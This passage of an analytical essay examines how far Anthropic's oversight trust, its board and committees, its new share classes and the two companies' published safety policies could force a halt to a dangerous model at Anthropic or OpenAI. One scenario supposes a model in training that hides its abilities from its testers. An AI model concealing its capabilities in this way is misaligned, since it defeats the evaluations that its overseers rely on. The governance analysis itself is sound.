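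Anthropic did not date the separate steps when it announced the Trust. It promised only that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, by 2027.

In May 2025 the Trust appointed Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix and a former director of Facebook and Microsoft, to Anthropic's board (*Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, Advanced Television, 2025). Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026. *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026) called his arrival the tipping point, and Anthropic confirmed that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board.

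By then the board had seven members, so a majority was four. Before Narasimhan joined, Anthropic listed the other six as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Hastings and Chris Liddell. The Amodeis are founders and executives, and Razavi is from Spark Capital, an investor, so the Trust's four were almost certainly Liddell, Hastings, Narasimhan and Kreps, who co-founded the software company Confluent.

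The trustees elected a majority of Anthropic's board more than a year before the four-year limit. The limit was the latest date at which they would gain the right to do so, and fundraising could bring that date forward. Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the year before mid-2024, Time reported, and $141.1 billion in all by June 2026, according to a passage of the prospectus quoted on the blog thezvi. The trustees may well have had the right to elect a majority long before they used it. If so, they had less influence over the board during that time than the charter allowed, and only they were responsible for that.

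The assurance that Anthropic's general counsel gave investors during OpenAI's crisis became weaker once the Trust had appointed a majority of the board. It was well founded in November 2023, when the Trust was at the first stage of its plan and had appointed one of the five directors. By April 2026, four directors appointed by the Trust could have met and dismissed Amodei, with the same number of votes that OpenAI's directors had used to dismiss Altman.

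NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* correctly reports that the trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's CEO directly and have to act through the board. The share structure Anthropic adopted for its listing made this harder, because the Trust now needs a board committee's consent to fill the seventh seat.

### Who the trustees are

Four people were serving when Anthropic listed its shares, as far as its announcements show:

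| Trustee | Field | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health; runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security; runs the Center for a New American Security | Before 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; former dean of science at Harvard | October 2026 |

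Only Shah remains of the first five trustees. The others were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined.

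Cuéllar stayed about seven months. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief*. He reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, according to Dastin (2026), *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason not to upset its executives, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company. A rule that made former trustees wait a year or two before joining would remove most of that reason.

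His departure left three trustees out of five until Stubbs joined about eleven weeks later, on 21 October. During that time Anthropic was preparing the share structure that would give its founders 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. Weinberg and Pau described the plan on 18 August as a way to balance the Trust's powers. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have decided the Trust's position on the plan. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* notes that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, so the Trust still had one vacancy a few days before the prospectus became public.

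### Do the trustees know enough about AI?

The blog thezvi read that prospectus closely and concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The list of trustees supports this. In 2023 Anthropic described the trustees as having backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three fairly well, but nobody covers AI safety. Stubbs comes closest. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and he has written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI models, which can answer the same question differently each time. That experience is useful for judging a safety report, but it is quite different from knowing how a model might deceive the people testing it.

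Anthropic argues that the Trust needs a broad range of expertise because AI could do many kinds of harm. In Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment, Shah said the Trust needed people who understood competition between countries. When announcing Fontaine's appointment, Anthropic cited the growing overlap between AI capabilities and national security. It presented Bernanke as someone who had studied financial crises and then led a central bank through one.

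A better argument than any of these is that trustees choose directors rather than test models. Their job takes judgment about people and the nerve to act when everyone around them wants to wait. A former head of the Federal Reserve has made decisions that markets and politicians hated, which an alignment researcher may never have had to do.

That argument works well for choosing directors in ordinary times and less well for a dispute over a halt. Suppose Anthropic's engineers and its head of research disagree about how dangerous a model in training is. The trustees have to decide whether directors who side with the head of research are being reasonable or reckless. They could ask outside experts, but they would first have to recognise that the disagreement was serious. Having just one trustee with the right background would make them much more likely to recognise this, and that trustee would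 know which experts to call. The Trust's fifth seat was empty and could have gone to such a person.

Some of the trustees' work also looks more like advising than supervising. Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research, which may teach him a good deal about the company but has little to do with deciding whether it should stop.

### What the trustees can find out

Weinberg and Pau describe the election of directors as the Trust's "one major formal power". The trustees' other rights mostly concern information.

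Anthropic's charter entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Anthropic calls these terms "protective provisions". In venture capital, that phrase usually means investors can block a transaction, but the Trust's provisions entitle it only to notice. They also cover only board actions, while executives normally decide what to train and when to release it. A sale of the company would presumably require notice, but a large training run might not, unless it is on the list of covered actions.

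The Trust's agreement with the company is more useful because it lets trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose, according to Morley and his co-authors. "Resources" could plausibly include Anthropic engineers' time, or money for an outside laboratory to examine a model. The company may refuse for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential information, or when a request would take clearly unreasonable effort that "manifestly exceeds" the benefit. These standards are demanding, and Anthropic would have a hard time defending their use to withhold a safety test.

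The exception for customers could matter more than it seems, because some of the best evidence that a model is dangerous comes from what customers have done with it or what it has done inside their systems. The company could properly withhold customers' names and data, but a cautious lawyer might withhold everything about the incident.

Under an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic also sent the trustees its reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model. Weinberg and Pau report that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. So the trustees probably hear about most large problems around the time the directors do.

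The trustees still depend on what executives choose to bring to those meetings. Unlike the committee at the fictional developer Harrow, they can ask for test results between reports, but that helps only if a trustee suspects something is wrong. The surest remedy is to have safety researchers report directly to the trustees, or to hire a small staff who work only for the Trust and read internal results every week. The published descriptions of the Trust mention neither arrangement.

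### The board after the listing

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. The Trust now exercises its power through a single Class T share, which the trustees vote as a unit. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the share pays nothing and the trustees cannot sell it.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs its board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so an executive runs board meetings. Hastings is the lead independent director, a role that usually involves chairing meetings without executives. Directors who wanted to discuss a halt without the Amodeis present would presumably go to him.

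The Trust gives outsiders power over the board, but it has also let an insider take part in choosing directors. Because a single holder elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from some of its usual rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

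The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither has worked on AI safety. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, in an industry where companies must prove a product safe before selling it, and has presumably seen promising drugs fail late and at great cost. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House. His experience suits him to oversee the usual corporate risks, such as lawsuits, debt and fraud.

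Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its authority to a committee, so Anthropic's board could let this committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, stop a release, a training run or the internal use of a model without asking anyone else. The Standard's account names the two members but doesn't mention this power. Without it, the committee can study a danger and recommend a halt, but its members have only two of the board's seven votes. Even if the board delegated the power, a majority of directors could take it back at their next meeting, so the committee would be most useful against executives and of little use against the rest of the board.

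### The Trust and OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the right to hold back a release, but no published document gives a similar right to any trustee or committee at Anthropic.

| | Anthropic's Trust | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a release | By replacing directors | Only if the board delegates the power | Yes, directly |
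| Stop a training run | By replacing directors | Only if the board delegates the power | Arguable |
| Remove directors | Yes, those it elects | No | No, but the Foundation's full board can |
| Members on the company's board | None | Both | Apparently three of five |
| AI researchers among its members | None | None | Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano |

The difference matters most when a release is close and the objection is modest. If Kolter's committee wants two more weeks of testing, it can require them without removing anyone. Anthropic's trustees can ask for the same delay, but if management and the board refuse, their only remedy is to publicly remove directors of a listed company worth more than a trillion dollars. Executives know that few trustees would do that over two weeks, so the trustees' influence over small delays depends almost entirely on how far the board respects their advice.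 Because that advice is private, outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever delayed a model.

In a long dispute over training, the Trust's power to choose directors has some advantages. A board clearly has authority over training, whereas OpenAI could contest an SSC order to stop it. If the trustees could assemble a board majority that favoured a halt, those directors could stop training, internal use and release together, dismiss a chief executive who resisted, and keep the halt in place for as long as they held their seats.

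But OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has more of this power. It appoints every director of the commercial company, while Anthropic's Trust elects a bare majority and needs consent for one of those seats. On paper, then, the Foundation has both the direct veto and the stronger indirect power.

Anthropic's advantage is its trustees' independence. None of them sits on the company's board, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. This makes the trustees more likely to want to overrule management over a dangerous model. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do so far more easily, since three of its five members' votes would be enough to block the release.

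## Who can overrule Anthropic's Trust?

Since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its founders have been better placed than anyone else to overrule the Trust. They are expected to control the committee that can block the Trust's choice for one of its four board seats. They can probably also change or end the Trust's powers if enough employees vote with them. Even before the listing, Anthropic's 2023 design for the Trust gave stockholders a way to bypass the trustees.

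### The failsafe

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and it called these provisions a failsafe. There is a good case for a failsafe, because a few people with no money in the company were about to gain power over its board under an untested design, and investors wanted a remedy in case the trustees turned out to be foolish or corrupt. But Anthropic did not say how large the supermajorities had to be, so outsiders couldn't tell how easily investors could remove trustees who were merely inconvenient.

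*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, made the voting thresholds public by quoting a copy of the charter that its author had obtained from the State of Delaware. To change the charter's terms on the Trust, stockholders had to win either a vote in each of three groups separately or a larger vote among all the general voting shares together. Either way, 75% of the board also had to agree.

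| Vote needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Or one vote of all general voting shares, without Class T | 75% | 85% |

ailabwatch had earlier asked whether the Trust might be powerless. Its author judged the thresholds before November 2025 "pretty low", since founders and ordinary majorities of investors could meet them. The later thresholds were harder to judge, because they depended on who held each kind of share. Amazon and Google were an obvious concern. They had supplied most of the money that Anthropic raised in the year before mid-2024, as Time reported. That concern has since faded, because both now get shares without ordinary votes.

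How well the board's vote protected the Trust depended on how many directors the trustees had elected. On a board of five, 75% means four directors. If the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of them would have had to vote to weaken it. If it had elected only one, the other four could have weakened it without that director's vote. The trustees had the right to elect a majority from November 2024 but did not use it in full for 17 months, and during that time the Trust had less protection than the charter offered.

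Two clauses of that charter were also hard to reconcile. One set out the votes needed to change the Trust's terms, while another seemed to forbid Anthropic to weaken the holder of Class T stock for as long as the stock existed. ailabwatch suspected a misreading. A later version was clearer. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the charter as it stood six weeks before the listing and found no clause that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the Trust agreement, the private contract that governs the trustees.

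The company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce that agreement in court, and ailabwatch feared that they could use this right to subvert the Trust. The fear seems somewhat overstated, because a plaintiff would have to show a judge that the trustees had broken the agreement, and trustees who asked for a halt after reading an alarming safety report would have a good defense. It is a bigger problem that the terms are secret. In early October 2026 the Trust agreement was still private, and so was a separate Voting Agreement that the Trust appears to have signed. loops pointed out that the Voting Agreement might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

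### Five classes of shares

The listing introduced a new set of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October and amended in November, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General stockholder matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | The same matters, with 50.1% of all the votes | No |
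| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's Class N stock carries almost no votes, unlike the Class N stock that gives the OpenAI Foundation control of OpenAI. thezvi lists Google and Amazon among those who get Anthropic's Class N shares. These shares generally convert to Class A shares and gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

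General matters include stockholder proposals, most mergers and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Founder LLC always has 50.1% of the votes on these matters, however many shares Anthropic issues. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, explains that the company recalculates the weight of the Class F share for each vote. If the Class A holders had 10 billion votes, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion. Doubling the number of Class A shares would also double the weight of the Class F share.

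The seven founders each have one vote on how Founder LLC votes, and a majority decides, though some decisions need more than a majority. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes, but Dario Amodei cannot direct them alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, Founder LLC generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders, so other investors decide the outcome.

The founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they like. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion of these shares for the seven founders together, counting some options and stock awards. At the first-day trading price, that is roughly an eighth of the company's shares. If the founders could vote all of them the same way, the shares would add about six percentage points to the 50.1%.

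### Can founders and employees together overrule the Trust?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. If he is right, the outcome of a dispute with the Trust could depend on the employees' shares. Class E stock has no financial value, and its holders do not vote on ordinary business.

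Several facts fit his reading. Founder LLC already wins any general vote that needs only a majority, so the founders don't need employees' votes there. But even with their own Class A shares, the founders would have only about 56% of the votes, far short of a supermajority like the 85% in the old charter. A separate employee vote would let the founders and employees together make a change that the founders could not make alone. According to Mowshowitz, the company also plans for the two classes to expire together, which would make sense if they exist partly to be used together.

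Fairly good evidence suggests that the founders would need employees' votes to overrule the Trust, but the number they would need is unclear. The prospectus's cover pages do not list the "limited matters" on which employees vote, Mowshowitz's summary of his main findings gives no threshold, and Libnanews reports only that Class T has its own conditions for amendment. If a bare majority of Class E votes were enough, the founders could probably win them in an ordinary year. If 80% or 90% were required, a minority of worried researchers could block the change.

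Mowshowitz adds that employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more weight to people who have given up some of the profit they would make from a rising share price. They may care more than most about the company's mission, and some will be the safety researchers whose warnings started the dispute. But an employee who has pledged shares to a malaria charity may not want them to lose half their value before the charity can sell them.

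OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, so they had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and also vote. A vote is slower and more public, because a listed company has to send its stockholders a document explaining what it wants them to approve. If the founders asked staff to take away the trustees' power during an argument over a dangerous model, they would have to make the case in writing, where the press and regulators could read it.

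### Delaware's class vote

Delaware law gives the trustees some protection against charter amendments that would weaken their share. Under section 242(b)(2) of the state's company law, the holders of a class of stock get a separate vote on any amendment that would change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of that class for the worse, even if the charter does not give them one. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it can block such an amendment.

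This means the founders could not overrule the Trust in the simplest way, by using their 50.1% to delete the Class T share's rights from the charter, even with a friendly board. It also supports loops' view of the failsafe, because if any harmful amendment needs the Trust's vote, a failsafe that works without the trustees' consent must use something other than an ordinary amendment.

A Delaware charter can make the rights of a class depend on future events, including a vote by other stockholders. If Anthropic's charter provided from the start that Class T rights end when founders and employees vote to end them, that vote would carry out the charter rather than amend it, so the trustees would have no class vote to cast. Anthropic has prepared for the stock to end in some way. A Reuters report carried by KSL quotes the filing's explanation that such arrangements "preserve long-term flexibility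 if circumstances change".

The Trust agreement leaves another gap, because Section 242(b)(2) protects whoever holds the Class T share, regardless of how the holder makes decisions. If stockholders can rewrite the agreement or replace the trustees, the Trust can vote the share in favour of giving up its rights.

It is harder to predict whether the Trust could block a merger that changed its rights. Delaware courts treat mergers and charter amendments as separate procedures with separate votes, so a class's right to vote on amendments doesn't automatically extend to mergers. A company can merge with a shell company it owns and give its stockholders new shares with different rights. Careful lawyers draft class rights to cover changes made "by merger" as well. If Anthropic's charter has such wording for Class T, the Trust can block this manoeuvre too. Otherwise its best defence is that the board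 must approve a merger before stockholders can vote on it.

### The seventh director

Reports of the listing disagreed about how many directors the Trust controls. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, wrote that it can appoint and remove four of the seven. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a September draft of the prospectus, also counted four. The Associated Press, in its report for Boston 25 News, said the Trust directly elects three directors and the other stockholders elect three. It said the Trust nominates the seventh but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee.

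Both counts describe the same four Class T seats, of which the Trust freely controls only three. The Associated Press gives the more exact account. Anthropic's wording allows for the exception, since the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. Mowshowitz also noticed that one seat is "trickier" than the others.

The Trust had already lost its earlier board majority. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, left in May 2026, weeks after Vas Narasimhan's appointment had created that majority. loops noted that by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So the Trust's directors could not outvote the others while Anthropic was preparing its new share structure.

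The consent rule also protects whoever already holds the seventh seat. The trustees cannot remove that director unless the committee agrees, and the founders cannot do so because only the Trust can start the process. A seventh director could therefore defy both sides. The trustees have their best chance to influence a later dispute when the seat is empty and both sides must agree on a name, which may be before either has a particular model in mind.

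The founders' control of the committee may be weaker than it looks. A board majority can normally choose who sits on the board's committees, so a seventh director who sided with the trustees could join the other three in replacing the committee's members. The trustees would then control the seat. Anthropic's lawyers must have thought of this, and the charter or bylaws may well guarantee the founders their places on the committee.

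### A training run that the founders will not stop

Suppose that in spring 2027 the trustees read test results suggesting that a model in training hides its abilities from its testers, and they ask for the run to stop. The founders think that the tests are unreliable and that stopping would give a rival the lead. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for the board to decide on releasing a dangerous model. The prospectus probably gives the board no explicit mandate over training either. The board can still claim the decision, since Delaware law puts it in charge of the business.

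The trustees start with the three directors they freely control. If one hesitates, they can replace that director. A sole holder can do this in writing within a day, unless the charter requires a meeting. But finding a respected person willing to join a board in the middle of a fight could take weeks. US securities rules require a listed company to report a change of directors within four business days, so investors would soon know something was wrong.

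The outcome then depends on the seventh seat, assuming the three directors elected by stockholders side with the founders. Two of the three are Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the founders choose the third with their 50.1%.

| Seventh seat | Votes for a halt | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trustees | 4 | 3 | The board orders the run to stop |
| Sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The run continues |
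| Empty | 3 | 3 | The motion fails and the run continues |

An empty seat therefore helps the founders, because halting a run needs a majority, but continuing one needs no vote. If the chief executive can still break ties, the empty seat helps them further, since they could use his extra vote to pass their own motions.

If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees can do little more inside the company. They can resign publicly, or give their evidence to regulators if confidentiality rules allow it. They probably couldn't sue over the board's duty to balance profit with the public benefit, because the Trust's single share is far below the minimum holding for such a suit. A stockholder with a large enough stake could bring the case instead.

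The founders would need to respond only if the seventh director sided with the trustees, and their easiest response would be to delay. Dario Amodei could accept the board's decision in principle but ask for a second set of tests, or argue that stopping halfway would waste most of what the training run had cost. This might gain him two or three weeks while training continued. The four directors could end the delay by dismissing him, but they would then need a successor whom the engineers would obey, which OpenAI's board failed to find.

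The founders could also try to change the charter, but four of the seven directors would refuse to propose the amendment, so the founders would first have to win over the seventh director. The stockholder vote would then take at least some weeks, and more likely two or three months, because a listed company must first prepare and send out the papers. Anthropic may also have kept the old rule that 75% of the board must approve changes to the Trust's terms. If so, six of the seven directors would have to agree, including at least two of the three whom the Trust freely controls.

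A merger would be slower still, because it also needs the board's approval and then at least 20 days' notice to stockholders. A sale to another large company would also bring months of review by competition authorities. The old charter required Anthropic to give the Trust five days' notice before a transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. ailabwatch's author would have preferred a 2% threshold. Five days is enough to call a board meeting, if the directors still support the trustees.

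The founders can resign quickly, and no class of shares can prevent it. If they announced that they would leave unless the board reversed itself, the four directors would face the pressure that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023, with seven departing leaders to replace instead of two. The Straits Times reports that a founder who quits can be removed from Founder LLC, so founders who left could lose their share of the 50.1%. This makes them more likely to threaten resignation than to carry it out, but the threat may be enough to make the board reverse itself.

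If Mowshowitz is right about the vote, the founders could also use it, together with the employees. It would matter most if the charter lets them hold it without the board's approval, because the four directors could not then prevent it. The vote would still take weeks to organise, and the halt could stay in force in the meantime. A six-week halt would set the company back about as long as the delay that Amodei himself ordered in November. The founders could respond to a halt of that length faster by means that need no vote.

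### When most of the founders have left

Founder LLC is meant to be temporary. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic buys back the Class F share for nothing. The process therefore takes 540 days from the day the number of eligible founders falls below three. Libnanews adds that other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

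The date may be far off, because "successors" to the co-founders also count towards the minimum, according to The Straits Times. The arrangement could therefore outlast most of the original seven.

As founders leave, their control becomes more concentrated before it ends, because each continuing founder has one vote. Directing the 50.1% takes four of seven members, three of five, or two of three. If the last three members included Dario and Daniela Amodei, the two siblings could decide most stockholder votes. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic's arrangement, which spreads power over seven people, with SpaceX's, which concentrates it in Elon Musk, but that contrast will weaken as founders leave.

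Once the Class F share is gone, the Class A holders will elect the three other directors and decide general matters alone. Class E will also expire, so the founders and employees will no longer have a joint vote. If Class T is still in place, the Trust will keep its right to appoint directors. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point. It would at least be the strongest single power on the board, especially if the committee's say over the seventh seat ends along with the founders' shares.

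The trustees might still find it harder to act quickly. KSL reports that after the founders' shares end, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, and stockholders will elect one group each year. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors on such a board only for cause, which means misconduct, not a disagreement about safety. Unless Anthropic's charter keeps the Trust's right to remove its directors at will, trustees who disagreed with a director could have to wait up to three years to replace that director.

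### Protection from investors and from trustees

Founders of technology companies often keep special voting shares when their companies go public. The shares are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, which gives Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Evan Spiegel of Snap as examples. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying a CNBC report, says Anthropic's prospectus warned buyers that the founders' votes could make it harder to remove directors or to complete a merger or takeover bid that management does not want.

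This arrangement protects a halt well if the founders support it. The founders and the Trust together choose all seven directors, and other investors cannot outvote the founders on any of the seats. An activist fund that bought billions of dollars of stock after a pause could complain, sue or sell, but it could not change the board. The founders' 50.1% also protects the Trust. Other investors cannot win a supermajority of the general votes without Founder LLC, so they could no longer use a failsafe like the old one against the trustees unless the founders joined them.

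When the founders oppose a halt, the same votes work against the Trust, because they make three directors owe their seats to the founders and give the founders one of the votes needed to change the Trust's powers. The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, but the remaining fifth of an average founder's stake is still worth about $4 billion. Sincere belief may be a stronger obstacle than money, because people who founded a company thinking they would be more careful than their rivals will find it hard to accept that they should be the ones to stop.

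The founders' 50.1% can be defended as protection from investors, but the consent rule for the seventh seat cannot, because investors cannot fill a Class T seat. The rule restrains only the trustees. Anthropic could have kept the Class F share unchanged and let the Trust choose all four of its directors freely.

The rule can also be defended as a check on the trustees. If they decide by simple majority, three people with no financial stake could otherwise take control of a company worth over a trillion dollars. They could be wrong about a model, or a government or a rival could put pressure on them. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Giving the founders a say over one seat reduces that risk, but it also makes the company rely on the founders' character in the kind of dispute where the Trust would be most needed.

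A narrower rule could have guarded against foolish trustees while weakening the Trust less. It could let the committee reject a nominee for the seventh seat once or twice, but give it no say over removal. The founders could then keep out somebody plainly unsuitable, but could not leave the seat empty until the trustees gave in.

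## Do the companies' safety policies require a halt, and who decided the pauses of 2026?

A trustee or committee member who wants a halt has an easier case if she can show that the model meets the conditions of a published promise to halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such a promise among the features that developers' policies share. The developer commits to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before suitable protections are in place. Anthropic withdrew its version in February 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 policy included one, but the chief executive had the final say on when it applied.

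### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they were, and it committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if it could not provide the protections that the next level required. Anthropic could relax this rule only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was near. Later versions were looser and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had already passed the same danger threshold without those safeguards, though Anthropic promised to acknowledge the resulting risk.

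Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It rebuilt the policy around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safety work. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic will rarely have to pause under that test, because Amodei himself estimates that American developers are no more than a few months apart most of the time. If a few months is too short to be a significant lead, the company will almost never have to pause. If it is long enough, the company might have to pause just after a strong release but could resume once a rival caught up, even if its next model was more dangerous than the last. The new condition therefore lifts the requirement when the race is close,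 which is when executives are most tempted to cut corners.

The trustees could not have blocked the change. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees could have had more influence through the board, but they did not finish appointing a majority of directors until seven weeks after the new policy took effect. Anthropic has not disclosed what advice they gave.

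### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the closest thing to a duty to halt at either company. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the High level in any of these categories needs strong safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development. For all three categories, OpenAI's instruction is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

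This rule covers training, which the published powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may not. Outsiders can also partly recognise its trigger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, which testers can check.

The trigger for self-improvement is much less useful. A model is Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which the framework does not define further, or if it has produced a generational improvement in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is an advance like that from o1 to o3 in four weeks. If OpenAI waited for three months of evidence at that pace, it would produce about three new generations of models before the halt began.

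Management also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the panel's members and chair and makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. He or his designee can decide without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster".

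The SSC can review those decisions and demand information, and the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary. OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, when the nonprofit's board could still give the company orders directly. Since the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation's board has had to rely mainly on its power to appoint the company's directors. Anyone using the policy to stop a training run would therefore first have to establish which board it refers to.

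Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously" confirm the release and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's test because the rival must have released a dangerous system, not merely be close behind. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met most of them, and several companies could each lower their safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful company.

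The chief executive also decides on amendments, after the advisory group makes a recommendation, so he can rewrite the rule that is supposed to restrain him. In 2025 OpenAI also put off some of the hardest drafting. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when OpenAI thought it might have reached that level, Axios published *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

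### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would be worked out in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI's executives can avoid the promise without openly breaking it. They can believe that OpenAI will get there first, which is easy when the leaders are months apart. They can doubt that a commercial rival is value-aligned, or put the chance of AGI within two years at 45%, just below the better-than-even chance that the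 Charter gives as a typical trigger. Nobody is appointed under the Charter to settle these questions, and the other project has no right to demand help.

Since the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's directors have had to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. A director who wanted OpenAI to stop competing with another project and assist it would therefore have to argue that the 2018 promise to do so is part of the mission. That argument is reasonable, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company that would have to give up its business.

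### Do state laws hold companies to their policies?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by thezvi, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

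The law leaves most of the framework's content to the company, so it requires a halt only from a developer whose framework promises one. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from its Preparedness Framework, for this purpose. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical definition almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt further development. OpenAI promises in the document not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it "may" approve continued development and internal use where the risk is acceptable.

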